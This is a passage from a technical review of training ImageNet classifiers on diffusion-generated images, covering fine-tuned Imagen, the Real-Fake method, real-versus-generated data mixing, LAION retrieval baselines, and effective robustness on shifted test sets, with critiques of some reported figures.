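Google's Imagen made poor training images from short class descriptions, but after Azizi and colleagues fine-tuned it on ImageNet photographs, it made some of the best on record. Most of the experiments so far used photographs only indirectly, through their captions or as validation images. Researchers can also use photographs to train the generator or the classifier's last layers, or mix them into the classifier's training set.

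### Fine-tuning Imagen on ImageNet

Imagen uses one model to draw a 64 by 64 image from the prompt and two more to enlarge it, first to 256 by 256 and then to 1024 by 1024. Azizi and colleagues fine-tuned the first two models on ImageNet's training photographs, with the class name as the caption, so that a name like "papillon" was paired with pictures of dogs. They did not fine-tune the third model because ImageNet has few large photographs. Fine-tuning took 210,000 steps for the first model and 490,000 for the second, on 256 of Google's TPU v4 chips.

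They then generated as many images per class as ImageNet has, with little guidance for the small image and none for the enlargements. At 256 by 256 pixels, the FID was 1.76 against the training photographs and 2.81 against the validation photographs. The next best generator in their comparison had an FID of 2.77 against the training photographs. For rough comparison, Vashist and colleagues got 0.85 for 50,000 real training photographs.

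| Training images for a ResNet-50 | Top-1 accuracy on photographs | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CDM, a diffusion model trained only on ImageNet | 63.02% | 84.06% |
| Fine-tuned Imagen, 256 by 256 | 64.96% | 85.66% |
| Fine-tuned Imagen, 1024 by 1024 | 69.24% | 88.10% |
| Photographs | 73.09% | 91.47% |

CDM was not trained on web data, yet classifiers trained on its images came within two points of those trained on Imagen's images at the same resolution. Much of the accuracy therefore seems to come from the ImageNet photographs rather than Imagen's earlier training. Larger images added another four points, although Azizi and colleagues shrank them to 256 by 256 before training the classifier. They suggest that the larger images capture more useful structure.

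The remaining gap of about four points depends on a simple training recipe from 2019. Azizi and colleagues also trained eleven other combinations of network and image size with stronger recipes, and there generated images were 6.2 to 8.4 points behind photographs.

### Real-Fake: matching the distribution

Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 instead, and they derived their method from the bound in the first section, which requires generated images to follow the same distribution as photographs. With $p$ for photographs and $q$ for generated images, this comes down to two conditions:

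$$q(x) = p(x) \qquad\text{and}\qquad q(y\mid x) = p(y\mid x)$$

The first equation means that the generated images as a whole look like ImageNet. The second means that an image would get the same label in both sets.

For the first condition, they use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the average features of two sets of images. They take the latents of Stable Diffusion's autoencoder as the features. The real side is the latent $z_0$ of a photograph. The generated side is the denoiser's estimate $\hat z_0$ of that latent, which it makes after noise has been added. Rearranging the noise formula shows that the two differ only by the error in the predicted noise:

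$$z_0 - \hat z_0 = \frac{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}\,(\epsilon_\theta - \epsilon)$$

If every noise level gets equal weight, the factor in front disappears. For a batch of $N$ images, the discrepancy then satisfies

$$L_{\text{MMD}} = \Big\lVert \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N (\epsilon_i - \epsilon_{\theta,i}) \Big\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \lVert \epsilon_i - \epsilon_{\theta,i}\rVert^2 = L_{\text{diffusion}}$$

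because the squared length of an average is never greater than the average squared length. The right-hand side is Stable Diffusion's ordinary training loss, so ordinary training already lowers an upper limit on the MMD. Yuan and colleagues add the MMD itself to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{diffusion}} + \gamma\,L_{\text{MMD}}, \qquad \gamma = 0.05$$

Suppose a batch has two images, each with an error that is a single number. Errors of $+1$ and $-1$ give an ordinary loss of 1 and an MMD of 0, while errors of $+1$ and $+1$ make both equal to 1. The MMD term therefore penalises mistakes that the whole batch shares, such as making every picture slightly too bright. It compares only averages, so it would not penalise a loss of variety. It also compares photographs with denoised versions of the same photographs, not with images generated from scratch.

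For the second condition, they give the generator more information about each class. The prompt contains the class name, a BLIP-2 caption of a photograph and the average CLIP embedding of randomly chosen photographs of the class. They fine-tune with LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

Finally, they start generation from the latent of a real photograph with noise added at a strength of 0.75, instead of from pure noise. A strength of 0.75 usually means that the noising process runs three quarters of the way to pure noise, so some of the photograph's layout and colour can survive.

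| Training images (ImageNet-1K, ResNet-50) | Number | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-Fake, 1× | 1.3 million | 70.9% | 89.9% |
| Real-Fake, 2× | 2.6 million | 72.9% | 91.1% |
| Real-Fake, 5× | 6.4 million | 74.5% | 92.1% |
| Real-Fake, 10× | 13 million | 76.0% | 93.1% |
| Photographs | 1.3 million | 79.6% | 94.6% |

With the same generator and similar captions, Lei and colleagues had reached 54.06%. Accuracy was still rising slowly at 13 million images. Between 1× and 10× the original number of images, the error fell from 29.1% to 24.0%, a slope of about 0.08 on logarithmic axes. At that rate, matching the photographs would take about 90 million images. On smaller problems, the generated images overtook the photographs at 2.5 times the original number for a ten-class subset and 6.5 times for ImageNet-100.

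Yuan and colleagues also switched the parts of the recipe on and off for ImageNet-100, which shows what each contributes.

| Recipe (ImageNet-100) | Accuracy on photographs |
|---|---|
| Class names and captions only | 66.0% |
| Fine-tuning with the ordinary loss | 73.3% |
| Fine-tuning with the MMD term | 73.8% |
| Starting from photographs, no fine-tuning | 76.3% |
| Starting from photographs, fine-tuning with the ordinary loss | 78.3% |
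| All parts together | 80.0% |
| Training on the photographs themselves | 86.3% |

Starting from photographs added 10.3 points without any fine-tuning. The MMD term, the part justified by the derivation, added 0.5 to 1.5 points, depending on which other components were used.

*Mind the Gap Between Synthetic and Real* reports a similar effect when photographs replace the text prompt. The researchers used a version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 that accepts the CLIP embedding of an image, and generated one picture from each ImageNet-100 photograph. Accuracy rose from 40.3% with text prompts to 66.6%, still 21 points below training on the photographs.

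### Can a generator trained on ImageNet replace it?

*Mind the Gap Between Synthetic and Real* objects that the approach of Azizi and colleagues is "not completely data-free", since anyone who can fine-tune a generator on ImageNet already has ImageNet. The objection applies even more to Real-Fake, which bases each generated image on a particular photograph. Its 70.9% result mostly shows how much of ImageNet's training value the generated images preserve, and gives little evidence of what Stable Diffusion itself has learned about the classes.

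The owner of private photographs could keep them and share only the generated images, or a classifier trained on the generated images. Yuan and colleagues tested this on the ten-class subset by fine-tuning the generator on half of the photographs, training classifiers on the generated images and then running a membership inference attack. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, they report a true-positive rate of 0.001% for generated images and 0.01% for private photographs.

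Those figures cannot be right as printed, because random guessing would find 0.1% of the members. The percent signs are probably a mistake. As fractions, the figures would be 0.1% (no better than guessing) and 1% (ten times better), which would support their conclusion. But the subset has only about 12,800 training photographs, so a 0.1% false-positive rate means about six photographs from the unused half.

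*Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?* (2025) examines the same recipe and points to a different risk. Each generated image keeps the label of the photograph it started from, so a classifier could still memorise a mislabelled example. The fine-tuning itself caused no significant leak in the paper's membership tests. Training the classifier on photographs as well may also remove the privacy protection, since *When T2I Synthetic Data Backfires* (2026) warns of greater privacy risks from training on a mixture of real and generated images.

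The other argument for replacing the photographs is scale, because a generator can turn 1.3 million photographs into 13 million images. On ImageNet-100, Yuan and colleagues found that training on enough generated images beat training on the photographs. But anyone who has the photographs can use both, and adding just one generated image per photograph gave 88.2% accuracy, against 86.3% for photographs alone. Scale is therefore a better reason to add generated images than to discard the photographs.

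### Real photographs in the last layers

Photographs can also be added after the classifier has trained on generated images. *Mind the Gap Between Synthetic and Real* did this to find where in the network the accuracy gap arises. The researchers treated a ResNet-50 as 18 layers: an opening convolution, 16 blocks and a final classification layer. They trained it on one kind of image, froze the first $N$ layers, then reset the rest and trained them on the other kind. All tests used ImageNet-100, where training on photographs gave 87.8% accuracy and training on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 gave 64.8%.

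When the early layers were trained on photographs and the rest on generated images, the first 14 layers raised accuracy by at most 2.0 points. Layers 15 to 17 together added another 18.4 points.

The reverse experiment gave a matching result. A network with its first 16 layers trained on generated images and its last two on photographs was only 3.5 points less accurate than one trained entirely on photographs. Freezing the 17th layer too, so that only the final classification layer learned from photographs, lowered accuracy by another 11.3 points to about 73%, still eight points higher than training every layer on generated images. Training loss rose as accuracy fell, which suggests that the features from generated images did not suit the photographs, rather than that the network had overfitted.

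Early layers respond to edges and simple patterns, and later ones to combinations that distinguish the classes, so the result fits Sariyildiz and colleagues' observation that the claws of generated crabs did not distinguish the two crab classes. But layers 15 to 17 also hold more than half of a ResNet-50's weights, so retraining them replaces a large part of the network.

Training the last layers takes few photographs. The researchers trained the first 16 layers on generated images and the last two on an eighth of the photographs, about 160 per class. Accuracy was about 7 points below that of a network trained on all the photographs, compared with 20 points below for a network trained from scratch on the same eighth.

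They also tested several simpler explanations for the gap. Normalising the colours with each dataset's own statistics raised the generated images' score by only 1.1 points. When they removed texture from the training images by restyling them as paintings, the gap was 25 points, slightly more than before. Adamkiewicz and colleagues had found that the gap narrowed when they reduced images to depth maps, but they changed the test images as well as the training images.

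### Adding generated images to photographs

Training on a mix of photographs and images from a fine-tuned generator usually works better than training on photographs alone. Azizi and colleagues added 1.2 million generated images to ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs and trained a range of classifiers.

| Network | Photographs | Generated images | Both | Gain over photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
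| ResNet-50 | 76.39% | 69.24% | 78.17% | +1.78 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.59% | 72.38% | 80.15% | +1.56 |
| ViT-S/16 | 79.89% | 71.88% | 81.00% | +1.11 |
| DeiT-L | 82.22% | 74.60% | 83.05% | +0.83 |
| ResNet-RS-152 | 82.81% | 74.46% | 83.10% | +0.29 |

All twelve combinations of network and image size improved when generated images were added to the real ones, so the fine-tuned Imagen must supply something new. A generator could raise generated-to-real accuracy by memorising the training photographs, but copies would add nothing to a training set that already contains the originals.

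Adding generated images to real photographs tends to help less as the baseline improves. Strong training recipes already crop, recolour and blend the photographs, which may provide some of the same benefit. Yuan and colleagues' ResNet-50 reached 79.6% on ImageNet-1K photographs, and mixing in generated images added only 0.3 points. That is no more than the spread among three repeated runs on their generated images (70.6% to 70.9%). Mixing added more on ImageNet-100 (1.9 points) and on the ten-class subset (2.1 points).

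Ravuri and Vinyals found that adding images from earlier generators to real training photographs lowered top-5 accuracy for almost every generator they tested. The evidence for Stable Diffusion without fine-tuning is mixed. Azizi and colleagues summarise two earlier studies as finding no gain on ordinary ImageNet validation photographs, but in one of them, by Bansal and Grover, adding generated images improved a ResNeXt-101's accuracy by about a percentage point.

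*Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition* (2026) compares several ways of adapting the generator and finds that the choice of method affects the gain even for common objects the generator already draws well. Fine-tuning helped most on CIFAR-100, a dataset of tiny pictures, because it made the generated images look more like the real ones. Fine-tuning cannot help much if the generator remains poor. In *ScoreMix* (2025), adding images from a generator trained on a small dataset of 200 bird species did not improve accuracy.

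### Too many generated images

Azizi and colleagues then kept the 1.2 million photographs and added more and more generated images. The totals in the table include the photographs.

| Total training images | Generated share | Accuracy, 256 by 256 images | Accuracy, 1024 by 1024 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 million | 0% | 76.39% | 76.39% |
| 2.4 million | 50% | 77.61% | 78.12% |
| 3.6 million | 67% | 77.16% | 77.48% |
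| 4.8 million | 75% | 76.52% | 76.75% |
| 6.0 million | 80% | 76.09% | 76.34% |
| 12.0 million | 90% | 75.04% | 73.70% |

Accuracy was highest with equal numbers of photographs and generated images. The benefit of adding generated images was gone at 6 million images, and at 12 million the classifier trained on the larger images was 2.69 points less accurate than one trained only on photographs.

A classifier that draws its training images evenly from the pooled set learns from a blend of the two distributions. With $n_r$ photographs and $n_g$ generated images, the blend is

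$$p_{\text{mix}} = \frac{n_r}{n_r+n_g}\,p + \frac{n_g}{n_r+n_g}\,q$$

Each added generated image therefore gives the classifier another example but lowers the weight of the photographs, the only training images from the test distribution. As the number of generated images $n_g$ grows, the blend approaches the generated distribution $q$, and accuracy should fall towards what generated images achieve alone.

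Fixing the share of photographs in every training batch can separate the two effects. *Understanding Trade offs When Conditioning Synthetic Data* (2025) did this for object detection, with batches that were half real on average. Performance kept improving as the researchers added generated images. If the same held for ImageNet, much of the reversal would come from diluting the photographs, and a different training procedure could avoid it.

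Dilution does not explain everything in the table. The 1024 by 1024 images were better than the smaller ones at every dataset size up to 6 million but clearly worse at 12 million. At 64 by 64 pixels, accuracy kept rising to 12 million. Azizi and colleagues suspect that generated images add more at low resolution because tiny photographs contain less information, and that the generator's biases cause the decline at high resolution.

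The gain from extra generated images also grows slowly compared with that from extra photographs. *Exploring the Equivalence of Closed-Set Generative and Real Data Augmentation* (2025) fits a formula for this on ImageNet-100, using a generator that learned only from the photographs already in the training set:

$$\frac{n_{\text{syn+}}}{n_{\text{base}}} \simeq 0.94^{\,n_{\text{base}}/13{,}000}\left(37.84^{\,n_{\text{real+}}/n_{\text{base}}} - 1\right)$$

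Here $n_{\text{base}}$ is the initial number of photographs, and $n_{\text{syn+}}$ is the number of added generated images that would raise accuracy as much as $n_{\text{real+}}$ added photographs. Starting from 26,000 photographs, 2,600 more would raise accuracy as much as about 10,000 generated images, or about four per photograph. If the formula holds that far, 13,000 more would match about 118,000 generated images, or about nine per photograph. The guidance scale was 4, which is high compared with the earlier experiments and may have made the images less useful.

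Folguera-Profitós and Piera-Jiménez (2026) found the same pattern in a review of 160 medical-imaging studies. Models trained only on generated images usually did worse than models trained only on real ones, but adding generated images to real ones raised classification accuracy by a median of 4.3%.

### Choosing and weighting the generated images

Instead of adding every generated image with equal weight, a classifier could learn more from the useful ones. Du, Zhao and Li (2026), in *On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection*, train a second, small network to set a weight $w_i$ for each training image. They use real validation images to judge the weights. Let $g_i$ be the change that image $i$ asks for in the classifier (its gradient), and $\bar\gamma$ the change that the validation images ask for. The agreement between them is

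$$a_i = \bar\gamma^{\top} g_i$$

In a simplified version where every image has its own weight, an image's weight rises if $a_i$ is above the batch's weighted average and falls if it is below. Images that push the classifier in the same direction as the validation images therefore get more weight.

Du and colleagues show that this rule tends to reinforce itself. As some images gain weight, the average rises and becomes harder for the others to match, until a few images dominate the batch. The small network's training signals then become very noisy. They reduce the noise by using batches of 1,024 images, instead of the 64 used in an earlier method. They also give the network measurements such as each image's distance from the centre of its class and from its nearest validation images.

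The selection method raised average accuracy across four benchmarks from 68.26% to 73.75%, using about as many generated images as original training images on each. Some common filters did much worse. Choosing images by their CLIP similarity to the class name changed accuracy by between −0.17 and +0.02 points. Filtering with a classifier trained on the training images lowered accuracy by 3.6 to 5.4 points, but the same filter trained on validation images raised it by up to 2.6 points.

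The gain may be smaller on ImageNet. In all four benchmarks, the training images deliberately differed from the test images, while the validation images matched the test images. The weights also applied to the real training images, so some of the improvement probably came from correcting that mismatch rather than from removing bad generated images. With only five validation images per class, the method still gained 3.7 points over no selection on three of the benchmarks.

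### Retrieving photographs instead of generating images

Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION-2B, the English part of LAION-5B, which contains many photographs of ImageNet's classes. Instead of generating images, a researcher could search LAION-2B for those photographs and train on them. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* argues that any benefit from generated images should be measured against this alternative.

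The argument starts from a basic result in information theory. If $T$ is the task, $D$ the generator's training data and $S$ the images it generates, and $S$ depends on $T$ only through $D$, then

$$I(T;S) \le I(T;D)$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. Generating images cannot create information about a class that the web images lacked. It could still make that information easier to use, for example by producing a thousand clean pictures of a class that is hard to find by searching. Whether it does is a matter for experiment.

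The researchers started from a CLIP model (ViT-B/16) that had itself trained on LAION-2B and fine-tuned it for five tasks, including ImageNet-1K, on one of two kinds of image:

- Generated images came from Stable Diffusion 1.5 at a guidance scale of 2.0, with prompts that the language model Llama 2 wrote from the class names.
- Retrieved images came from a search of LAION-2B. For ImageNet, the search looked for images and captions whose CLIP embeddings were closest to phrases containing the class name.

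They applied the CLIP filter described earlier to both collections and removed retrieved images that resembled the test photographs. As a further check, they removed 145,370 retrieved images (5.6% of the set) that resembled ImageNet's training photographs, and this barely changed the results.

They measured accuracy in two ways. The zero-shot score uses the fine-tuned model without further training. Linear probing freezes the model and trains a new final layer on the task's real training photographs, so it measures the quality of the model's features.

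The paper plots its ImageNet accuracies without listing them, but the plots clearly show that fine-tuning on generated images lowered zero-shot accuracy, and adding more of them lowered it further, while retrieved photographs improved it. Adding more generated images made little difference to linear-probing accuracy.

The largest gains from generated images were on FGVC-Aircraft, a dataset of aircraft models. With 139,000 images of either kind, generated images raised linear probing accuracy from 64.9% to 68.7%, and retrieved photographs raised it to 82.7%. Matching the linear probing accuracy of 15,000 retrieved photographs took 500,000 generated images. Even then, the zero-shot score was 28.9% with generated images and 39.5% with retrieved photographs, so the generated images had improved the features without teaching the model to tell the aircraft apart.

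Generating images also took a lot of compute. A million images took 12 hours on 64 A100 graphics processors, and the filter then discarded 70% of them. Computing embeddings for all two billion LAION captions took about two hours on 100 processors and only had to be done once.

### Why retrieved photographs did better

The researchers propose two causes: small flaws that the generator leaves in every picture, and wrong content. Their generated Airbus A320s often had the wrong arrangement of engines or wheels, and some generated flutes did not look like flutes. CLIP still gave three of these flutes similarity scores of 0.263 to 0.285, above the 0.249 that a retrieved flute needed to pass the filter. Generated images had higher CLIP scores than retrieved ones on average, so the filter could not remove the problem.

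To separate the two causes, they added noise to the retrieved photographs and had Stable Diffusion remove it. This adds the generator's flaws to a picture but keeps much of its content. More noise, on a scale from 0 to 1, changes the picture more. Any amount of noise lowered accuracy on aircraft, while accuracy on ImageNet did not fall noticeably until the noise reached 0.5. On both, photographs altered with noise of 0.5 were still better for training than images generated from text, so the flaws alone cannot explain the gap.

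Real-Fake uses nearly the same operation, with a strength of 0.75, and this step improved performance more than any other part of its recipe. The two results suggest that much of a photograph's value lies in its content and composition, which remain when Stable Diffusion redraws the details.

Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.3 also did worse than retrieval, so the result did not depend on one version of the generator. Mixing did not help either, and on aircraft, adding generated images to the retrieved ones lowered accuracy. Azizi and colleagues did find gains from mixing, but their generator had been trained on the target photographs and their classifiers were trained from scratch.

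That difference in starting point limits the conclusion, because a CLIP model trained on LAION-2B has already learned much of what it could learn from either kind of image. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* cites a 2023 study by Burg, Wenzel and colleagues that trained ResNets from scratch. When few photographs were available, adding retrieved images worked better than adding generated ones, even when the researchers had fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on the task. On the full ImageNet-1K, the two worked about equally well.

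The researchers say generated images could still be useful where retrieval falls short. Retrieval is impossible when the generator's training data is secret, private or too large to download. At the time of the study, the early Stable Diffusion models were the only modern text-to-image generators with public training data. Retrieval is also limited by how many suitable photographs exist in the data. LAION-2B yielded only 139,000 usable aircraft photographs, while accuracy from training on generated aircraft images was still rising at 500,000 images. The researchers see the most promise in generating combinations of concepts that are rare or missing in the training data, where a search would find few or none.

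## Shifted test sets, new tasks and reliability

People use classifiers on photographs like ImageNet's, but also on drawings, pictures taken from odd viewpoints, noisy images and objects that ImageNet leaves out. On some of these, training on generated images lowers accuracy much less than it does on ordinary ImageNet, and sometimes raises it.

### Five shifted test sets

Researchers study distribution shift with test sets that keep ImageNet's class names but change the images:

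- ImageNet-V2 has new photographs, which its makers collected by repeating ImageNet's procedure.
- ImageNet-Sketch has about 51,000 sketches of the 1,000 classes.
- ImageNet-R has 30,000 renditions of 200 classes, such as paintings and sculptures.
- ImageNet-A has 7,500 photographs of 200 classes, chosen because a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet got them wrong.
- ObjectNet has photographs of objects in unusual positions and settings, and 113 of its classes overlap with ImageNet's.

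Bansal and Grover used four of these sets (all but ImageNet-A) to test five kinds of network. They trained each network on ImageNet's photographs, on 1.3 million images that Stable Diffusion 1.5 made from 80 caption templates, and on both together. The networks trained only on generated images reached about 30% on ImageNet. Adding the generated images to the photographs left ImageNet accuracy unchanged but raised accuracy by about 15 points on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R and by about 1 point on ObjectNet.

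The table shows results for one of the networks, ResNeXt-50. The last two columns give the FID between each test set and the two kinds of training image, computed class by class and then averaged.

| Test set | Trained on photographs | Trained on generated images | Trained on both | FID to photographs | FID to generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 78.4% | 32.4% | 78.4% | – | – |
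| ImageNet-V2 | 68.5% | 26.2% | 66.5% | 179 | 223 |
| ObjectNet | 40.6% | 19.4% | 39.4% | 224 | 255 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.0% | 21.6% | 40.1% | 248 | 210 |
| ImageNet-R | 42.2% | 37.4% | 56.2% | 225 | 190 |

The FIDs are high because each class has few test images, but the two figures in each row can still be compared with each other. The generated images are closer than the photographs to the sketches and renditions, where adding generated images helps. The photographs are closer to ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet, where adding generated images had no effect on this network or slightly hurt it.

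The combined training set is twice as large as either part, so extra data and longer training might explain some of the gain. Bansal and Grover also replaced some of the photographs with generated images, keeping the total at 1.3 million. Accuracy averaged over the four shifted sets still rose at first as the generated share grew. It then fell by about 15 points when the share rose from three quarters to all of the set, so the classifier needs some photographs in training even to do well on drawings.

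### What the prompts contribute

Six of the 80 templates are for a sketch, a drawing or a doodle. If the researchers used the templates equally often, about 100 of the 1,300 pictures in each class were of this kind. Other templates are for paintings, sculptures, tattoos and origami, which resemble the images in ImageNet-R. On ImageNet-100, Bansal and Grover varied what they added to the photographs to test how much these templates matter.

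| Added to the ImageNet-100 photographs | ImageNet validation | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.7% | 28.4% | 49.8% |
| Stable Diffusion, "a photo of a" | 87.4% | 35.7% | 59.5% |
| Stable Diffusion, "a rendition of a" | 87.4% | 46.3% | 67.8% |
| Stable Diffusion, 80 templates | 86.8% | 48.4% | 71.2% |
| A diffusion model trained only on ImageNet | 86.7% | 27.9% | 55.0% |
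| DeepAugment | 86.7% | 45.2% | 67.2% |

Prompts that asked only for photos gave somewhat more than a third of the full gain on ImageNet-Sketch and almost half of it on ImageNet-R. Prompts that asked for renditions gave most of the rest. The diffusion model trained only on ImageNet gave no gain on sketches, which suggests that Stable Diffusion's gain there comes from the drawings in its web training data.

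DeepAugment, which distorts existing photographs and needs no text-to-image generator, came within four points of the 80 templates on both sets. Someone who only wants a classifier that recognizes drawings may therefore not need generated images.

### Fine-tuning the generator removes the benefit

Fine-tuning a generator on ImageNet photographs made its images much better for ordinary ImageNet accuracy, as the previous section showed, but worse for accuracy on shifted test sets. Bansal and Grover fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the photographs for one epoch and generated a second set of 1.3 million images.

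A ResNeXt-50 trained only on the new images was more accurate on ImageNet than one trained only on the original generator's images (38.1% against 32.4%), but much less accurate on ImageNet-Sketch (9.4% against 21.6%) and ImageNet-R (18.4% against 37.4%). Training on the photographs plus the new images gave 28.2% on ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 40.1% for the photographs plus the original generator's images. On ImageNet-R, the photographs plus the new images gave 41.5%, slightly below the 42.2% from photographs alone.

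This is probably because fine-tuning trains the generator to produce images like ImageNet's photographs when given a class name. Such images are better substitutes for the photographs, but they add little that the photographs lack.

### Effective robustness

Raw accuracy on a shifted set mixes two things, because a better classifier usually does better everywhere. Suppose that one classifier falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and another from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on the shifted images, but it has lost much more. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a measure that takes ordinary accuracy into account:

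$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is the accuracy of classifier $f$ on the standard test set and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is its accuracy on the shifted one. The function $\beta$ gives the shifted accuracy expected of an ordinary classifier with the same standard accuracy. The difference $\rho$ is the effective robustness, which is 0 for a classifier that does exactly as expected.

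To find $\beta$, Taori and colleagues fitted a line to the accuracies of 78 ordinary ImageNet classifiers, plotted on logit axes, which replace each accuracy $a$ (as a fraction) by $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$. The line predicted accuracy on ImageNet-V2 almost perfectly and accuracy on ObjectNet very well. Among accurate classifiers, the best effective robustness they found on such sets was about 2 points, from a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of 1,000.

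They also warn that effective robustness alone doesn't make a classifier useful, since a training method can raise $\rho$ while lowering accuracy on both the original and shifted test sets. They therefore also require a gain in accuracy on the shifted test set, which they call relative robustness.

### An impossible baseline

Bansal and Grover report an effective robustness of 49.9 points on ObjectNet for classifiers trained only on generated images. That would be about 25 times the best figure above. Rearranging the definition shows what the baseline must have been:

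$$\beta = \mathrm{acc}_2 - \rho = 19.4 - 49.9 = -30.5$$

An ordinary classifier cannot have an accuracy of −30.5%. The calculation combines the accuracy of one network with an effective robustness averaged over five, but this cannot rescue the figure. For the baseline to reach even zero, the five networks would have to average 49.9% on ObjectNet, and they got only about 30% on ImageNet itself. The other shifted sets give these baselines:

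| Test set | Reported effective robustness | Accuracy (ResNeXt-50) | Implied baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 9.1 | 26.2% | 17.1% |
| ImageNet-R | 45.3 | 37.4% | −7.9% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 37.8 | 21.6% | −16.2% |
| ObjectNet | 49.9 | 19.4% | −30.5% |

The cause is probably how they fitted $\beta$, which they describe as a linear fit to standard classifiers. Those classifiers have ImageNet accuracies of roughly 70% to 80%. On ordinary axes, a line through the photograph-trained ResNeXt-50 and the implied baseline falls 1.55 points on ObjectNet for every point of ImageNet accuracy lost. It reaches zero at about 52% ImageNet accuracy, so every classifier below that level gets a negative baseline and an inflated score.

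Logit axes prevent this, because any point on a logit line converts back to an accuracy between 0% and 100%. A logit line with the same height and slope at the photograph-trained ResNeXt-50 would predict about 7% accuracy on ObjectNet for a classifier with 32.4% on ImageNet, which would make the effective robustness about 12 points. This estimate is rough because the line still extends far beyond the classifiers that define it.

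The effective robustness scores for classifiers trained on both real and generated images are not affected, because their ImageNet accuracy is close to that of the standard classifiers. These scores were 14.9 on ImageNet-Sketch, 16.7 on ImageNet-R, 2.3 on ObjectNet and 0.5 on ImageNet-V2, in line with the raw gains in accuracy.

### Comparing classifiers of equal accuracy

It is better to compare a weak classifier trained on Stable Diffusion images with an equally weak one trained on a smaller set of photographs. According to *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), changing only the size of the training set changes accuracy but not effective robustness, so this comparison is fair.

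Fan and colleagues tested every ViT-B in their scaling experiments on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. The first four rows of the table show classifiers with nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet-V2, used here as the standard test set, and the last three show those with the largest training sets. All the generated images come from Stable Diffusion at a guidance scale of 2.

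| Training images | Number | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 0.25 million | 45.1% | 3.6% | 19.6% | 10.2% |
| Generated, captions | 1 million | 45.3% | 7.2% | 35.7% | 19.5% |
| Generated, class names | 8 million | 44.9% | 8.0% | 50.4% | 31.0% |
| Generated, 80 templates | 2 million | 45.1% | 7.5% | 61.9% | 39.7% |
| Photographs | 1.3 million | 68.8% | 18.7% | 42.2% | 31.2% |
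| Generated, captions | 64 million | 55.0% | 16.0% | 53.2% | 32.2% |
| Generated, 80 templates | 64 million | 49.6% | 11.5% | 69.3% | 44.7% |

Among models with equal accuracy on ImageNet-V2, those trained on any of the generated sets were more accurate on all three other test sets than those trained on photographs. With the set generated from the 80 templates, the difference was 42 points on ImageNet-R and 30 on ImageNet-Sketch. Training on generated images therefore gives effective robustness, and this comparison shows it without an extrapolated baseline.

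The comparison with all 1.3 million photographs is more useful, because somebody who has the photographs would train on all of them. In this comparison, classifiers trained on generated images score higher on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch and lower on the two test sets of photographs. The number of generated images needed to overtake the photographs depends on the prompt. With the 80 templates, the classifier was already ahead at 1 million images (52.9% on ImageNet-R, against 40.3% for the same number of photographs). With captions of ImageNet's own photographs as prompts, it overtook the full photograph set at 2 million images on ImageNet-R, but only at 32 million on ImageNet-Sketch. A classifier trained on images from Google's Imagen, also made from captions, had not caught up on ImageNet-Sketch at 8 million.

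### Gains on 100 classes, losses on 1,000

Sariyildiz and colleagues got mixed results with generated sets of ordinary size. The table gives top-1 accuracy for their ResNet-50 classifiers. All generated images used a guidance scale of 2.0.

| Training images | Validation | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ImageNet-100** | | | | | |
| Photographs | 87.4% | 82.5% | 39.1% | 58.4% | 25.6% |
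| Class name | 63.5% | 62.7% | 41.8% | 64.2% | 13.7% |
| Class name and definition | 64.8% | 65.0% | 33.8% | 51.4% | 14.0% |
| Class name and definition, 50× | 73.3% | 72.3% | 42.0% | 59.4% | 17.1% |
| **ImageNet-1K** | | | | | |
| Photographs, standard recipe | 76.1% | 71.1% | 24.1% | 36.2% | 0.0% |
| Class name and definition | 42.9% | 43.0% | 16.6% | 26.3% | 3.6% |

On ImageNet-100, the classifier trained on images generated from bare class names did better on sketches and renditions than the one trained on photographs, even though it scored 24 points lower on ordinary validation photographs. On ImageNet-1K, the classifier trained on generated images scored 7.5 points lower than the photograph-trained one on ImageNet-Sketch and almost 10 points lower on ImageNet-R. Its small lead on ImageNet-A is not meaningful, because that set contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified.

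The larger number of classes is one reason for the reversal, since it also widened the gap on ordinary photographs. The prompt is probably another. The only ImageNet-1K set that Sariyildiz and colleagues made at low guidance used WordNet definitions. On ImageNet-100, classifiers did worse when the prompts used definitions instead of class names alone, by 8 points on ImageNet-Sketch and 13 points on ImageNet-R. Definitions make the images more like photographs, which raises accuracy on the validation set but lowers it on drawings.

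This also fits the results of Fan and colleagues, who used 1,000 classes too. Training on images generated from class names at a guidance scale of 2 gave slightly higher accuracy on ImageNet-R than training on an equal number of photographs (41.0% against 40.3% at 1 million images), but lower accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch (23.0% against 29.4%).

### Features for new tasks

A classifier can also be useful for classes it never learned. Researchers usually test this with linear probing, which freezes the encoder (every layer except the last) and trains a new last layer on labelled photographs from the new task.

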